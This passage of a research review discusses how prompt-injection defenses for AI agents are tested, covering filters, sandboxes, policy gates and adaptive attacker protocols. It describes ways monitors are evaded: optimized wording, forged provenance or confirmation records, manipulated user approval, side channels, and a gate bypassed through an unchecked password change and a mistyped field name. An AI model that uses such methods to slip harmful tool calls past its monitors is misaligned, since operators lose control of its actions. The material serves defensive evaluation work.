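The single defenses performed differently when Yin let an attacker rewrite the injections over seven rounds. The keyword filter's ASR rose to 83.3% as the attacker found words that weren't on the list. The sandbox's ASR rose quickly to 30.0% and then leveled off. ASR stayed at zero for the gate and the hardened prompt, although by then the model was proposing the harmful call in 83.3% of cases with the gate and 36.7% with the prompt.

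Yin concludes that the gate provides a guarantee, while the prompt's zero attack success rate (ASR) depends on how one model behaves. This account of the two mechanisms is convincing, but the experiment didn't show the prompt failing. Yin separately tried to break it with false claims of authority and emergencies, and it held. Anyone who looked at utility alongside ASR would also have seen the large difference in usefulness without a theory of levels.

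On AgentDojo's banking suite, the contrast was much smaller. The ASR was 4.3% with no defense, 1.9% with the hardened prompt and 0.5% with the gate and sandbox, and the difference between the two defenses was not quite statistically significant. The hardened prompt no longer held the ASR at zero, but it also no longer reduced utility, which was 87.7% with the prompt, 86.6% with no defense and 79.7% with the gate and sandbox. In the other three workplaces, the gate and sandbox did not significantly improve on having no defense.

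The reasons for the remaining failures are more useful than the averages. All three successful attacks on the gate and sandbox in the banking suite changed the user's password. The gate classified this as a risky action, but its rule compared the recipient with an approved list, and a password change has no recipient. A second check, on email recipients, never ran because it looked for a field called "recipient", while the field in AgentDojo's email tool is named "recipients". The check blocked nothing, so it caused no complaints or false alarms. Yin also found that AgentDojo's scoring had missed 11 attacks.

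The classification is best treated as a proposal for now. Yin is the sole author and built the scenarios and defenses. Two AI raters agreed on the level of 20 out of 22 defenses, but they came from the same model family, and nobody besides Yin rated any. Yin acknowledges that agreement shows only that the procedure is repeatable. All ten predictions about how defenses would behave came true, but six of them concerned results in the PPMF paper, and Yin checked the other four only against abstracts. The paper leaves out four of the 16 predictions Yin had written down for this check.

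A higher level also doesn't mean a safer defense, because the level describes the design and the program may not match it. Yin puts the sandbox at level 3 and the gate at level 1 or 2, yet the sandbox let through more attacks than the gate. CaMeL is also at level 3, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in its interpreter.

### An attacker who knows the policy

Seven rounds of rewriting is a mild test compared with the searches that broke the model-side defenses. Narisetty and colleagues propose a more severe protocol for testing external enforcement. It targets defenses with available code, such as Progent and CaMeL, on the AgentDojo and ASB benchmarks. The attacker controls at least one source that the agent reads, knows the defense's design and policy, and can keep adapting, but can't change the model's weights or the enforcement code. The protocol's four families of attack test different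 assumptions.

| Attack family | What the attacker tries to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized text | Find wording that leads to a harmful call the monitor allows | Protection against an adaptive attacker |
| False provenance | Get untrusted data treated as trusted | Trust labels and stored records |
| Manipulated approval | Persuade the user to approve a harmful action | The value of a confirmation |
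| Side channels | Learn secrets from which actions the monitor permits | Limits on what the attacker can observe |

Besides the attack success rate (ASR), testers would measure the share of attacks the monitor misses, the agent's utility compared with an undefended agent's, how often the agent asks for approval, and how much extra computation the defense needs. How often the agent asks matters because a defense can achieve a low ASR by passing every difficult decision to the user, who may approve nearly all of them.

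Narisetty and colleagues have carried out only a small part of this protocol, with one handwritten attack on Progent. The protocol sets no minimum number of attempts, so even a weak search could comply. Running it on AgentDojo also can't show whether a deployed agent could bypass the monitor.

A monitor also looks better than it is when the agent ignores an injection, as may have happened in the Progent experiment. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) avoids this problem by including an attacker who has complete control of the model. This model always obeys, tries every attack in the library and sends repeated requests for approval. If the harmful calls still don't run, the monitor must have stopped them.

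The same paper lists the monitor, the policy, the tools' code, the label tracker and the approval channel as its trusted base. It judges each attack by whether a call that ran differs from what the user authorized, and the judging code doesn't use the defense. This makes the defense and the test less likely to share a blind spot, as they did when Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed disguised secrets. Testing with a fully obedient model still covers only the attacks in the library, so it doesn't replace a search for new ones.

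A proof needs different reporting from a measured rate, and *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports the two separately. Its measured defense stopped 94% of injections in a static test and did somewhat worse against an adaptive attacker that ran on a different model. Its proved property, that untrusted text can't authorize an action, held in all 12 attempts to violate it. Those 12 failed attempts alone would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 22% for such attempts. But confidence in the property comes from the proof, and the attempts serve to find any mistakes in the proof or in the program that implements it.

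### A row for each assumption

The attacks in such a protocol show whether a defense fails, but a company also needs to know which assumption failed and who could have prevented it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) takes a similar approach to jailbreak defenses by matching each defense's assumptions to signs of failure that a test can detect. It uses publicly circulating prompts rather than adaptive attacks, on the grounds that adaptive attacks are a lesser concern for a defense whose assumptions already fail against public prompts.

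A paper on agent defenses could include a table with one row for each assumption. Each row would list who is responsible for keeping the assumption true, since this is often unclear, as it is between tool servers and the applications that use them. It would have separate entries for missing and forged information, because missing information may only block legitimate work, while forged information lets an attack through. Each entry would give the measured attack success rate and utility, and describe how the operator would notice the problem.

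The entries below make up one row for PPMF, listed vertically to fit the page. The assumption is about the records of what the user has confirmed.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Each recorded confirmation comes from a user who approved that action |
| Who maintains it | The platform, which records confirmations from events in the user interface |
| Result when intact | ASR 0%; 100% of legitimate high-risk actions go through |
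| When missing | The gate denies the action. With 20% missing: ASR 0%; 78.4% of legitimate actions go through |
| When forged | The gate allows the action. With 10% forged: ASR 8.8% overall, or about 88% where the record is forged; 100% of legitimate actions go through |
| How the operator would notice | Missing: users have to confirm again or complain. Forged: only by comparing the log with a separate record of what users clicked |

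The last entry is an inference from Xu and colleagues' utility figures, because they did not test whether an operator would detect either fault. Missing confirmations stop about a fifth of legitimate actions, which people will notice quickly. Forged confirmations leave every legitimate action working, so a company that watches only for complaints will fix the missing confirmations, which are harmless, and overlook the forged ones, which are dangerous. To test for this, the company could occasionally plant a forged confirmation for a dummy account and check that something raises an alarm. Counting how often each check runs would have exposed the unused email check in Yin's gate.

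The row gives two figures for forged records because the 8.8% applies to random faults and the 88% to an attacker who can forge the record they need.

Most published defenses would leave some cells empty. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with labels that covered every attack in the benchmark, so they have no ASR for missing or false labels. Shi and colleagues didn't test Progent with the kind of loosened policy a frustrated operator might install. An empty cell is still useful because it shows a buyer which figure to ask for or measure.

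Filling in the whole table would be laborious but feasible. With five assumptions, testing the intact system and each fault by itself takes 11 benchmark runs, or about 6,900 cases on AgentDojo. Testing every combination would take 3⁵ = 243 runs. Most papers could include the 11 runs and add the few combinations of faults that seem likely to occur, such as a missing label and a loose policy.

### Whether readers remember the conditions

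Researchers disagree about how much a conditional claim is worth. Xu and colleagues say that PPMF's zero holds under stated assumptions and is not a claim of universal robustness. The safeguards they recommend, such as logs that nobody can rewrite, wouldn't protect against a compromised platform. But they argue that the safeguards make the trusted boundary "inspectable", so people can see what they are relying on.

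Conditional claims are normal in security. Encryption protects a message only if the key stays secret, and nobody considers a stolen key a flaw in the cipher. An owner who knows this condition knows to protect the key. PPMF's stress test similarly shows which records in an agent's memory need the most protection.

Narisetty and colleagues worry more about what readers conclude. They argue that the static tests of model-side defenses measured resistance to a known set of attacks but were "read as resistance to attackers". The later adaptive attacks support this argument, since defenses with published attack success rates near zero failed most of the time. Narisetty and colleagues see the same danger for external enforcement, even though their own company builds it. Every labeling scheme depends on someone assigning the right provenance, and they found that step under-specified in every system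 they surveyed.

It is harder to establish whether readers drop the conditions. Narisetty and colleagues list Progent's improvement from 39.9% to 1.0% in their comparison table without mentioning that the experimenters automatically approved every widening of the policy. But they describe CaMeL's zero as holding within its threat model, and Yin reports PPMF's zero together with its 8.8% under forged confirmations. All three citations are by specialists, and a company choosing a product may read less carefully.

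Conditional claims are easiest to justify when someone can check the condition. A company can restrict who writes to a confirmation log and audit the entries. It has much less control over whether a stranger's tool matches its description, and nobody has measured how often emails in ordinary inboxes carry the right trust label. Stating assumptions like those tells the company where the risk is, but not how to estimate or reduce it. Designers also leave some conditions unstated because they don't know about them, as with the email check that never ran.

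Narisetty and colleagues object mainly to how papers test and report their claims, and better reporting would answer much of their objection. An abstract that reports a 0% attack success rate could follow it with the rate under the most damaging failed assumption. A buyer who reads that attacks fail when confirmations are genuine but succeed 88% of the time when they are forged will know to ask who can write to the log.

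### What official guidance asks for

In its 2025 post, CAISI wrote that "evaluations need to be adaptive" and recommended repeated attempts and separate results for each attacker goal. The post is technical advice rather than a standard. Official methods for agents were still at an early stage in January 2026, when CAISI (2026) asked in the Federal Register for practices and methods for measuring and improving the security of AI agents.

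Guidance on ordinary benchmarks is somewhat further along. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31, 2026, on a draft guide for language models, and said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analyzing benchmarks may rely on implicit assumptions or misstate uncertainty. Treating 629 related cases as independent trials can misstate uncertainty in this way.

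The international guidance in Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) covers less of the problem. It leaves out agent evaluations and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for matters such as sandbox design.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, warns that a model used to screen for injections can itself be injected. An adaptive test should therefore attack the screening model as well as the agent.

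On November 9, 2026, NIST released a new draft that deals with agents more directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Maia Hamin of NIST and four co-authors, one of them from the UK AI Security Institute, classifies attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Shared terms for these would make different papers' threat models easier to compare. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, and is meant to inform later standards and practice guides. It is open for comment until December 18.
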